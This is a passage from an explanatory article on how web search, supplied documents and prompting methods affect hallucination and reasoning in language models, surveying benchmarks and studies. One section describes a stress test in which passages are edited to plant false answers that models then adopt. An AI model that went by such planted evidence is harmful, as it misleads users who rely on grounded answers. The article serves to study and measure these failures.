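However, the instructions discourage this. In law, for instance, they require a citation at the end of every sentence that relies on an authority or outside source. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, many about obscure or invented papers and artworks, Fan and colleagues found that models abstained much more often than in long answers. The long format with compulsory citations probably produces some errors that a plain question would not.

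Fewer wrong references can't explain the whole gain, though. Among claims with a correct reference, search reduced the share that the source didn't support from about 74% to 24% for Opus 4.5 and from about 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. These figures still measure how well a claim fits its cited source, which a model without search can't consult. The coding questions avoid this problem because they don't depend on citations. On those questions, search halved the error rate for GPT-5.2 Thinking but didn't help Opus 4.5.

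Whether the comparison is fair therefore depends on what it is used for. HalluHard is a suitable measure for a lawyer who has to file the citations and needs them to be right, but it probably exaggerates how many false statements search prevents. To confirm this, someone would have to check the same claims again against any reliable source, whether or not the model cited it.

### Short questions with one answer

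SimpleQA asks short factual questions, which a system with search can often answer by finding one page and copying a name or a date from it. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-4o Search Preview, an older OpenAI model, answers 90% correctly, and that GPT-5 Thinking with web search reaches 95.1%. About 3% of the benchmark's answers may be wrong, which would leave little room for a higher score.

Without search, the two small models that Kalai and colleagues tested answered about a fifth of the questions correctly, even when they guessed at nearly everything. Part of the gap is due to the larger model, so the gap doesn't measure what search alone adds. But search is well suited to rarely repeated facts like these.

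Search can reduce errors much less on well-documented subjects. On LongFact, a benchmark of long answers about topics that the web covers extensively, GPT-5 models can have a hallucination rate of about 1% without browsing. Search could then remove at most about one error per hundred claims, and it could add errors if it returned a bad page.

### Questions that take several searches

Some questions fall between the single lookup and the long cited answer, because their answers are short but take several steps to find. In one, the model must give the month in 2017 when the European Medicines Agency gave a certain status to the drug with the database number DB11978, so it first has to find out which drug that is. The question comes from FACTS, a test suite that Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) describe in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. Most of the suite's developers work at Google.

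FACTS has four parts. Parametric consists of 2,104 factual questions that models answer without any tools. Search has 1,884 questions, and every model gets the same search tool, Brave Search. In Grounding, models must answer using only a supplied document. Multimodal has questions about images. At the launch in December, Google DeepMind (2025) released 3,513 of the examples and kept the rest private so that developers couldn't train on them. Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, runs the tests.

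Some of the scores in the paper by Cheng and colleagues look like a measurement of what search adds:

| Model | Parametric | Search | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7% | 60.0% | 69.9% |

The two columns use different questions, so the increase from the first to the second, 43 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and less than one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, doesn't measure how much search helps. A typical Parametric question is who played the harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*, a single fact that Wikipedia contains. Many Search questions combine facts from two or more places.

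Cheng and colleagues also filtered the two sets differently. They kept a Parametric question only if five open-weight models all failed to answer it without tools. They removed every Search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. They also removed questions from one part of the Search set if a Gemini model answered them correctly with search, and in another part people wrote questions that Gemini 1.5 failed even with search. This could have made the Search set harder for Gemini models than for others.

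Cheng and colleagues removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered correctly without search, so its score without search on the remaining questions was zero by construction. With search, it scored 60.0% on them. This comparison is limited because it excludes the questions the model had already answered correctly, some of which it might get wrong with search. The model may also have been able to answer a few of the remaining questions on a second attempt without search.

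About half of the Search questions allow a better comparison. The suite's developers made these questions by replacing a name with a description, such as "Yoko Ono's spouse" for John Lennon. Before the final filter, they tested the questions on the Gemini models then available, which answered 30% correctly without search and 38% with it. A gain of eight percentage points is small for questions written to need search, but those models were older and evidently poor at planning a series of searches.

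Later models do much better with the same search tool. Scores on the whole set range from 60.0% to 83.8%, so much depends on what the model searches for and how it uses the results. The number of searches is a poor guide to the score. Grok 4 Fast averaged 4.7 searches per question, compared with 3.4 for Gemini 3 Pro, but scored only 67.3%.

The scores also don't show how often models abstain. Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer 16.9% of the Search questions and got about 10% wrong, while Gemini 3 Pro declined 4.4% and got about 12% wrong. Gemini ranked higher and gave more correct answers, but Claude gave slightly fewer wrong ones, which may matter more to a user who can look up the answers Claude didn't give.

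More recent scores suggest that a model can improve at search and recall while getting worse with documents and images. In March 2026, according to the newsletter writer Doroshenko, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 85.56% on Search and 78.93% on Parametric, both higher than Gemini 3 Pro's scores in the paper. However, another newsletter, The Aggregate Digest, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 67.71% over all four parts, against 68.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. If the scores are comparable, the newer model must have lost about nine points in total on the document and image parts.

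Google has an interest in the outcome, so the results call for some caution. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out that Google's own model tops the ranking, though it credits the developers with using outside sources, keeping a private test set and accepting models from other companies. Gemini models also grade the Parametric and Search questions, but they compare short answers with a known one, which leaves less room for favouritism than grading an essay.

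### When the document is already supplied

FACTS Grounding roughly tests how well a model answers when the right text is already in the prompt, as when a company includes the relevant section of its handbook. People wrote requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens, in fields such as finance, medicine and law, and the model must answer from the document alone. The best model in the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed only 74.2% of the time. Doroshenko reports that GPT-5.2 led in March 2026 with 76.17%.

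An answer fails FACTS if even one claim goes beyond the document, or if it is too vague to meet the request, so a quarter of answers can fail without a quarter of the statements being unsupported. If an answer contains 15 claims and each has an independent 2% chance of being unsupported, the chance that all 15 are supported is 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%. Because a low error rate per claim can produce a mediocre score per answer, it makes little sense to compare a FACTS score with a HalluHard rate.

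The graders also seem too strict. FACTS averages the verdicts of two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, on each answer. Cheng and colleagues compared these verdicts with human ratings of 320 answers, of which people considered about 79% grounded. The reported precision and recall imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted about 77% of these answers and GPT-5 only 64%, which would average about 70%, almost nine points below the human figure. They also imply that GPT-5 rejected 115 answers, 69 of which people had accepted. The true grounding scores may therefore be higher than the published ones, although the size of the bias could vary between models.

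Vectara, which sells RAG software, runs another test with supplied documents. Models summarise articles that the company keeps private, and its own detection program scores each summary. A model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that score below 0.5. In late 2025 the company introduced a larger and harder set of articles.

Large reasoning models did surprisingly badly on the new set. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all had error rates above 10%, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had about 3%. On HalluHard, by contrast, the larger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had lower rates than the same companies' smaller models. Unlike HalluHard, the new set tests summarization, which needs no knowledge beyond the article, so a model that adds background or draws its own conclusions can only do worse, even when what it adds is true.

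Vectara has a commercial interest in the subject, and a ranking based on one detector repeats that detector's mistakes. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a paper from the company's own project, Tamber, Bao and colleagues acknowledge the limits of such detectors and present a second judge that uses human-labelled examples. They also find that models frequently add unsupported information or contradict their sources even when the context is relevant. Because every model is given the article, these results show how many errors remain after a perfect search, not how much grounding reduces them.

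### Law, medicine and news

Benchmark questions are tidier than the ones people ask at work, and a finished product involves more than a model with a search tool. *Hallucination-Free?* by Magesh and colleagues (2025), the legal study from which HalluHard takes its questions, examined products that lawyers were already paying for. The team asked these products more than 200 legal questions in 2024 and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it.

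Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. The products still fell clearly short of their advertising, some of which had promised citations free of hallucinations. Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low partly because it gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. The comparison with GPT-4 is only a rough guide to the effect of grounding, because the products differed from it in more than their sources.

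These figures are now mainly of historical interest. In HalluHard, Fan and colleagues later tested models on many of the same questions and found error rates in law with search of 33.0% and 35.6%, which look no better. The two studies can't show whether legal answers improved between 2024 and late 2025, because HalluHard counted single claims, required exact citations and gave the models the open web, while the commercial tools in the earlier study had curated collections of cases.

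Kevin Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the medical sources that models cite support the models' statements. Their study, *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, covers seven models, 800 questions of the kind patients ask and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. A program compared each statement with its source, and doctors checked a sample of the results. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of the statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement.

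The unsupported statements seem to be concentrated in certain answers. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of being unsupported, 83% of answers with five statements would contain at least one. Only about half did, so some answers must have been mostly supported and others mostly unsupported. An unsupported statement may still be good medical advice, but the study didn't set out to measure the quality of the advice.

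*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a 2025 study organised by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on questions about current events. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers and found a significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing was seriously wrong in 31% of all answers, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, and 20% had major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information.

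The journalists didn't test the assistants without web access, so the study doesn't measure how many errors search prevented. Search must have prevented a great many errors about events after a model's training cutoff. The broadcasters were also judging the use of their own reporting, in which they have a stake. The 45% figure includes faults that vary widely in seriousness, so the 20% of answers with major accuracy problems is a better figure for judging whether to trust an answer about the news.

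## Why can an answer with sources still be wrong?

Even with web search, the best system in Fan and colleagues' test made unsupported claims about 30% of the time. Errors can start at any stage of a grounded system. The search may miss the right passage or return passages that don't contain enough to answer the question. The model may add claims that the passages don't support. The source may be false, or the citation may point to the wrong place. The reader sees only the final answer, which can look much the same whichever stage failed.

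### The search misses the right passage

A search ranks passages by how closely they resemble the question, and the closest passage isn't always the most useful. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) gives an example from an offline Android medical assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. Its sources are 87 guideline documents, split into 63,650 passages. For each question, the assistant puts the three closest passages into the prompt of a small model, Gemma 4 E4B.

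Ren compares two questions about the same patient, who is in her second trimester. One question uses the phrase "severe nausea". The search found a section on treatment, and the answer named several drugs and a full set of tests. For the other question, which uses the medical term hyperemesis gravidarum, the search returned the definition from the same source, a study exercise for students, and a general section that recommended "an antiemetic" without naming one, and the answer was just as vague. The collection contained the right text both times, but the search found it only for the everyday wording.

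To measure how often this happens, Ren ran 3,185 clinical questions through the search and had a large language model grade the passages for relevance from 0 to 6. For about 30% of the questions, none of the top three passages earned a 5 or 6, the grades for complete and specific content. The best of the seven search methods, a cloud service, had the same problem with about 25%. Some of those questions did have partly useful passages.

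Gaps in the collection explain some of the misses. Ren pooled the top 20 results of all seven methods on a separate set of 312 cases written by Kenyan nurses. The pool had a complete and specific passage for 89.4% of the cases and something relevant for 96.5%. Better ranking probably wouldn't help with the roughly one in ten cases that had no complete and specific passage, because the guidelines don't seem to cover those questions in enough detail.

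Similarity scores are too unreliable for filtering out poor passages. On the Kenyan cases, a cutoff of 0.50 kept 90% of the complete and specific passages, but these made up only 26% of all the passages kept. Raising the cutoff to 0.60 increased that share to 41% but discarded more than three-quarters of the complete and specific passages.

Finding better passages also didn't improve the answers. When Ren replaced the network that computes the embeddings, the share of relevant passages rose from 27% to 40% on the Kenyan cases. The share of expected key facts in the answers stayed at about 12.5%, compared with 17.8% when the model had no passages. A better prompt raised all of these scores, but the model still did best without passages. The share of key facts measures how complete an answer is, not how well it is supported. The model is also small, so the result may not apply to larger systems.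 Still, it shows that a model can receive a useful passage and make little use of it.

### The passages don't contain enough

A passage can be relevant without answering the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the context sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definitive and plausible answer. For the question "What country does Ali live in?", the sentence "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

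The definition of sufficient context doesn't require the information to be true. A system can therefore judge whether a context is sufficient before anyone knows the right answer, but a passage with a false answer can also count as sufficient.

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label each context as sufficient or insufficient, after its labels had matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. In Musique, a benchmark whose questions require two to four connected facts, 55.4% of the questions had insufficient context, even though the benchmark supplies 20 passages for each question.

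A model that lacks the information to answer a question should abstain, but adding passages made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Part of this decline is desirable, since some passages contained the answer. But all the models also gave wrong answers to many questions for which the passages lacked enough information. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context at all may make a model more confident.

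Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would be too strict, because the models still answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions. In others, the model filled a gap with knowledge from its training. One question asked who first voiced the character whose series includes the game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The model could learn from the context that this was a video game and that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but it had to work out that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series.

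These models date from 2024, but the problem persists in newer ones. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, tested 39 open-weight models by asking each question twice, once with a sufficient context and once with the key information altered so that the context no longer supported an answer. Keeping the question the same rules out the possibility that the unanswerable questions were simply harder. Averaged over the four parts of the benchmark, the results for some of the models were:

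| Model | Answered with insufficient context | Abstained with sufficient context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, reasoning off | 27.9% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, reasoning on | 56.6% | 2.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.2% | 48.4% |

Answering too readily was the more common error for 34 of the 39 models. Zhang and colleagues count any answer given when the context is insufficient as an error, even if it is correct, because the models were supposed to use only the context. Joren and colleagues are less strict and let models fill gaps with knowledge from training.

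Ten of the twelve Qwen models that can run with or without reasoning made this error more often with reasoning on. One of the two exceptions was Qwen3.5 9B, which had the best overall result of the 39 with reasoning on. For 64.4% of the questions, it answered correctly when given the sufficient context and abstained when given the insufficient one.

Training that reduces one of the two errors tends to increase the other. Zhang and colleagues found that more training examples with answers led a model to answer too often, while more examples of abstention made it abstain from questions it could have answered. Prompts have a similar drawback. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) reports that many models produced plausible content without evidence when the context was insufficient, and it recommends prompts that guide models to abstain. But it also found that models, especially smaller ones such as Llama 3.1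 8B, abstained when they had enough information.

### The model adds to the passages

Even when the context contains the right passages, a model generates each token from its parameters as well as from the text. Suppose a passage recommends a drug but gives no dose. Medical texts often state a dose after a drug's name, so the model may well add one. The dose could be correct, but the passage doesn't support it.

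Ren isolated this problem by giving three models the right passages for 2,989 questions about maternal and newborn health. Each model answered under three prompts. The basic prompt had made Gemma 4 evasive, and on about a third of the Kenyan cases the model only advised seeing a doctor. The second prompt therefore asked for concrete treatment advice, and the third also gave the answer the structure of a consultation. The table shows the share of answers that contradicted the passages or made a medical claim they didn't support:

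| Model | Basic prompt | Concrete advice | Concrete advice and consultation structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2.64% | 3.31% | 3.55% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 6.26% | 6.46% | 6.72% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2.51% | 3.71% | 0.97% |

No prompt eliminated these errors. For both small models, the more helpful prompts made the errors slightly more common. Under the second prompt, Gemma 4's unsupported additions rose from 28 to 55, while its contradictions fell from 51 to 44. The much larger Qwen model did best with the third prompt, so the same instructions can help one model and harm another. Ren wrote the second prompt to stop evasive answers. A prompt written mainly to forbid unsupported additions might do better.

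The true rates are probably higher. Ren used one model to flag suspicious answers and GPT-5 to sort them, so any answer the first model didn't flag counted as fully supported. To estimate what it missed, Ren had GPT-5 check 50 of the unflagged answers for each combination of model and prompt. Extrapolating from these samples gave error rates from 19.1% to 96.0%. The highest estimate was for Qwen with the third prompt, the combination with the lowest rate in the table.

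Ren considers the higher estimates unreliable because they mostly reflect the length of the answers. GPT-5 counted sound medical detail as an addition if it wasn't in the three passages. But such detail is unsupported, even if it is true. The table is therefore a better guide to obvious errors than to how often an answer goes beyond its sources.

Specific advice can contain dangerous errors. In tests of the whole system, Gemma 3n recommended 250,000 units of penicillin for syphilis instead of the correct 2.4 million. Claude Opus 4.8 identified the error, but Ren notes that clinicians still need to confirm such findings.

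### The source is false

A model can follow its source exactly and still give a wrong answer. Documents become outdated, their writers make mistakes, and on the open web someone may plant a false statement. Telling the model to abstain is a weak defence, because a false passage can look complete. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models that had to decide whether the evidence supported a valid answer. In one condition, the models received a passage in which a plausible wrong answer replaced the correct one, mixed with four passages that didn't contain the answer. The models should have abstained, but the instruction to do so failed, as the title indicates.

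Zhou and colleagues measured how often a false passage overrides an answer the model already knows. Their test, RAG-Stress, covers fifteen systems: seven models that users reach through an API, i.e. a connection to the developer's servers, four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four agents trained to search. Each system first answered questions from three benchmarks without any documents. Zhou and colleagues then edited one statement in a relevant passage so that it supported a false answer of the same type, such as another city. If K is the set of questions that a system had answered correctly without documents, then

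misleading rate = (questions in K where the system gives the false answer and not the correct one) / (all questions in K)

Leaving out the questions a system got wrong from the start separates errors caused by the passage from those the system would have made anyway. But each system is then scored on its own set of questions, so small differences between systems mean little.

Every system answered under both the strict and the soft prompt. The strict prompt gives the documents priority, while the soft one lets the model overrule documents that conflict with well-known facts. In one example, Llama 3 8B correctly answered "Tomb Raider" without documents. Given a passage edited to support "Uncharted", it kept its answer under the soft prompt but switched to "Uncharted" under the strict one.

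On TriviaQA, the misleading rates varied with the prompt and the position of the edited answer in the passage:

| Systems | Beginning, strict / soft | Middle, strict / soft | End, strict / soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| API models | 20.3% / 8.6% | 20.2% / 8.0% | 25.3% / 12.7% |
| Open models | 34.5% / 22.9% | 34.1% / 22.5% | 42.5% / 28.1% |
| Search agents | 47.7% / 36.9% | 44.2% / 35.7% | 52.2% / 40.1% |

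With the false answer at the beginning and the strict prompt, the API models gave up a correct answer in about a fifth of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 16.1% and HY4-Preview in 30.1%. The rate was higher with the strict prompt in every comparison, by an average of 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points depending on which of the three benchmarks was used. This is as expected, since the strict prompt instructs models to follow the documents. But even when the API models were allowed to overrule the documents, they adopted the false answer in 8.6% of cases.

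The results on medical exam questions were similar. On the English questions, the API models had misleading rates of 24.0% with the strict prompt and 11.1% with the soft one.

Averaged over all fifteen systems, false answers had the most influence at the end of the passage and the least in the middle. A separate check with two models and 300 questions confirmed only part of this pattern. With the strict prompt, false answers had more influence at the end than at either other position, but the difference between the beginning and the middle could have been due to chance. Text near the end may have more influence because the model reads it just before answering, but this explanation wasn't tested. Zhou and colleagues moved the answer within a single passage, so their results don't directly test the problem researchers call "lost in the middle", in which models overlook information halfway through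 a long context.

The main limitation of RAG-Stress is that it used fixed evidence with live search turned off. A search agent couldn't look for a second source, as it might in normal use, so the agent's high rates may not carry over to real searches. The rates also apply only once a false passage is in the context, and they don't measure how often a search would return one. Some of the edits were also flawed. Of the 1,000 that human reviewers checked, 88.1% met all their criteria, such as fluency and support for the false answer. The gap between the prompts was slightly larger when Zhou and colleagues counted only the edits that met all the criteria.

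### Obedience corrects some errors and imports others

Grounding is useful partly because a document can correct what the model learned in training, but when the two disagree, the model may have no way to tell which is right. Suppose a country raises its legal minimum of annual leave after a model's training cutoff. A model that follows its documents will give the new figure if the web page it receives is accurate, and a wrong figure if the page is inaccurate. A model that relies on its training instead will ignore both pages and give the outdated figure.

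The better policy depends on the subject. Suppose the passages are right 95% of the time and the model's own knowledge of a fast-changing subject is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. When one of them is right and the other wrong, the chance that the passage is the one that is right is

(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 68%

For settled facts that the model gets right 99% of the time, the same calculation gives only 16%, so a chatbot shouldn't trust every web page about national capitals. The soft prompt is meant to allow for this by mentioning well-known facts, but the model has to identify which facts are well known.

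Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the strict prompt leads models to correct more of their own errors, and found no clear benefit. They used 500 TriviaQA questions and compressed versions of two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. On questions the models had answered correctly without documents, the strict prompt raised the rate at which they adopted false answers by 14.0 percentage points for Llama and 9.7 for Qwen. The models also received accurate passages for the questions they had got wrong. Llama then answered 72.4% of these correctly with the soft prompt and 70.4% with the strict one, while Qwen answered 72.9% and 73.0%.

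The documents therefore corrected most of the models' mistakes under either prompt, but the audit found no evidence that the strict prompt corrected more of them. The 95% confidence intervals still allow for a gain of up to 1.0 point for Llama and 1.8 for Qwen. In the main test, the API models were also about equally accurate with either prompt when the TriviaQA passages were correct.

This suggests that the strict prompt did more harm than good on these questions. But most trivia questions have settled answers, so the audit largely didn't test the cases where the strict prompt should help most, which are those where a model is confident about something that has since changed.

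### The citation points elsewhere

A correct answer can also come with a citation that doesn't support it. The model might take a figure from a table but cite a nearby paragraph, or answer from what it learned in training and then cite a passage that only looks relevant.

*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 20 models, using 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs that averaged about 41 pages. The models had to answer each question and give the coordinates of a box around the paragraph, table or figure they relied on. A judge model marked the answers from 0 to 5. A response passed the strict test if its answer scored at least 4 and its citation was good. A citation counted as good if the judge gave it at least 4 for relevance or if the boxes matched at least 60% of the crucial evidence. Ma and colleagues identified the crucial evidence by hiding each part of the evidence in turn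 and checking whether a strong model could still answer.

| Model | Average answer score, out of 100 | Good answer and good citation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5% |

GPT-5.4 had the highest score for answers, but it passed the strict test much less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which passed it most often. Qwen3.6-Plus answered almost as well as either model but usually failed the strict test.

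The first column is an average mark and the second is a share of questions, so subtracting one from the other would be a mistake. But the average limits how many answers can have been poor. GPT-5.4's 87.1 equals about 4.36 marks out of 5. If the judge gave only whole marks, at least 68% of the answers must have earned 4 or 5, so at least 9% of the questions had a good answer with a bad citation. For Qwen3.6-Plus, the same reasoning gives at least 47%. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026), a later paper that uses some of the same questions, has a more direct measure, the share of correct answers that fail to cite appropriate evidence.

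Imprecise boxes caused only 1–5% of the failures in CiteVQA. Citations of the wrong page or the wrong part of a page caused 35–52%, and the rest were mostly wrong answers. But a model that is bad at producing coordinates could miss the right paragraph altogether. In one example, Qwen3-VL-235B answered correctly, but its boxes were blank or cut off the evidence. The weaker scores may exaggerate how often models would cite the wrong passage if they could cite passages by number. Ma and colleagues also used a Gemini model to build the benchmark, which may have favoured other Gemini models.

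Layout makes a difference too. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers but point to the wrong sources* reports top scores of 85.0 for academic papers and 63.3 for newspapers, magazines and similar publications, which tend to have busier pages. Questions that draw on several documents were also harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview located 68.9% of the crucial evidence when it was in a single document, but only 55.3% when it was spread over several.

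Citations to plain text can be wrong in several ways. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) classified 234 answers from Vicuna-13B, now a very old model, which received three passages per question and instructions to cite them. The cited evidence supported the answer in 44.4% of cases, supported only part of it in 24.8%, was irrelevant in 12.0% and contradicted it in 10.7%. The rest had other problems, such as unclear answers.

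These rates are out of date, but the categories are still useful. Partial support is easy to overlook because the cited passage is on the right topic and confirms some of the answer. An employee who checks "Five days, with your manager's approval" against section 6 of the handbook will find the five-day limit and may not notice that the section doesn't mention approval.

### Small error rates add up in long answers

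As with the FACTS scores, a low error rate per claim can still leave many long answers with at least one unsupported claim. If each of 12 claims has a 97% chance of being supported, independently of the others, all 12 are supported in about 69% of answers (0.97¹²).

The claims in an answer are rarely independent, because they often rely on the same passages. If the search returns the wrong section, several claims may be unsupported at once. This dependence doesn't change the average number of unsupported claims, which is 12 × 0.03 = 0.36 per answer, but it changes how they are distributed across answers. If the claims in each answer were always all supported or all unsupported, 97% of answers would be fully supported and 3% would be entirely unsupported. At the other extreme, if no answer had more than one unsupported claim, 64% of answers would be fully supported.

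Real systems probably fall in between. Suppose the search goes well for 90% of questions, and each claim in those answers has a 0.99 probability of being supported. For the other 10%, the probability is 0.79. The average is still 0.97, but about 80% of answers are fully supported instead of 69%.

If errors are independent, finding one unsupported claim doesn't change the probability that each of the other eleven is unsupported. In the mixed example, it raises that probability from 3% to 15%, because the probability that the search went badly rises from 10% to 70%.

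## How can a model's reasoning be guided?

A model that has the right passages still has to combine them, as when the chatbot must work out the unused leave and then apply the five-day cap. Researchers have developed four main ways to guide a model through such steps: having it write the steps out, splitting the question into smaller ones, taking a vote among several attempts, or giving it a guideline to follow. None of these methods changes the model's parameters. The papers that introduced the first three date from 2022 and tested models that are now obsolete, so their figures don't show what the methods would add today.

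### Writing out the steps

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) prompted models with eight example maths problems that included the working. Earlier prompts usually contained a few questions with only the answers. In one of the worked examples, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, so the solution first works out that the cans hold six balls and then adds five and six. The model continues the pattern when it gets a new question. Asked about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys six more, a model given examples with only the answers replied 27. With worked examples, it calculated that three apples were left, added six and answered nine.

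Researchers had already trained models to produce intermediate steps. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey by Jie Huang and Kevin Chen-Chuan Chang, mentions the "scratchpads" that Maxwell Nye and colleagues used for computer programs. The newer method needed only a few examples in the prompt, so nobody had to collect thousands of written solutions and retrain the model. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues soon found that a plain instruction to reason step by step could replace the examples.

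Written steps could help because a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. If it answers at once, it has little computation to spend on a problem with several stages. A chain of thought gives it more, and each intermediate result becomes part of the context for the next step. To find out which part of this matters, Wei and colleagues varied the prompt for LaMDA 137B, a Google model, on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems:

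| What the model writes | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Only the answer | 6.5% |
| A row of dots, then the answer | 6.4% |
| An equation, then the answer | 5.4% |
| The answer, then the reasoning | 6.1% |
| The reasoning, then the answer | 14.3% |

The dots added tokens without content and didn't help, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. Reasoning written after the answer didn't help either, which suggests that the examples did more than remind the model of relevant knowledge. Equations failed because the model had trouble turning a whole story into one line. In one problem, Mike scores four points in 20 minutes of ping pong and 25% more in the next 20. The model's equation took 25% of the minutes instead of the points. With a chain of thought, it worked out that he scored five points in the second period and nine in total.

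In the best-known result, a chain of thought raised the GSM8K score of PaLM 540B, a much larger model, from 17.9% to 56.9%. This was just above the previous record of 55%, which had required extra training and a separate checker. Small models got worse, with a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model falling from 4.0% to 2.4%. Models of this size tended to write fluent but illogical chains. Easy problems left little room for improvement, and on single-step problems even the largest GPT-3 model fell from 90.9% to 88.8%.

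A correct answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's chains that ended in correct answers and found nearly all of them sound. In one exception, the problem asked how many of 36 penguins remain after a third go swimming and another third go into a cave. LaMDA calculated that 12 were swimming and 12 were in the cave, then answered 12 without subtracting. The answer was right only because the three groups are the same size. Such coincidences are more common when a model chooses from a few options.

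Of 50 reasoning chains with wrong answers, 46% were almost right, with a small mistake such as a miscalculation or a missing step, and 54% contained serious misunderstandings. A calculator can fix only some of these errors, and adding one raised PaLM's score by less than two points.

### Splitting the question

Chain-of-thought prompting often failed when a problem needed more steps than the examples in the prompt. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) tried to solve this in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* by prompting the model in two stages. The model first lists simpler subquestions, guided by examples. It then answers them in order, ending with the original question, and the program adds each answer to the prompt for the next question.

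In one test, the model had to join the last letters of the words in a list, so that "think, machine, learning" becomes "keg". With least-to-most prompting, it first solves "think, machine" to get "ke", then only has to add "g". Given examples of two and three words, the model got 31.8% of 12-word lists right with chain-of-thought prompting and 74.0% with least-to-most prompting. The difference was larger on SCAN, a test in which the model has to turn commands such as "look thrice after jump" into a sequence of actions. On commands longer than those in the standard training set, accuracy was 16.2% with chain-of-thought prompting and 99.7% with least-to-most.

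On GSM8K, the method raised overall accuracy only from 60.9% to 62.4%. It helped more on problems with at least five steps, where accuracy rose from 39.1% to 45.2%, but accuracy fell slightly on problems with two. The hard part was finding the right subquestions. When people wrote them by hand, the model could solve almost every problem it had failed. A story about money or travel may not divide into parts as obviously as a list or a command does.

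The model can also answer each part correctly and then combine the parts wrongly. With least-to-most prompting, the model got 13 SCAN commands wrong. In seven of them, it treated "after" as "and", so it put the actions in the wrong order. For the leave question, the equivalent mistake would be to find the seven remaining days and the cap of five, and then add them.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that examples of how to split a problem rarely carry over from one field to another. A model given examples of splitting maths problems doesn't learn from them how to split "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", which requires comparing two dates. Splitting can also support grounding, because a system could search for each of those dates separately.

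### Taking a vote among several attempts

An early slip in a chain of thought usually carries through to the answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, reduced this risk by having the model attempt each question 40 times. Instead of always taking the likeliest next token, the program picked tokens at random in line with the model's probabilities, so the chains differed. It then extracted the final answer aᵢ from each of the m attempts and chose the most frequent one:

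chosen answer = the answer a with the largest Σ 1(aᵢ = a), summed over i = 1 to m

The term 1(aᵢ = a) is one if attempt i gave the answer a, and zero otherwise.

The method relies on correct chains agreeing on an answer more often than incorrect ones do. In one example, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. PaLM's most likely chain subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled chains reached the correct answer of 25 miles. One subtracted 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

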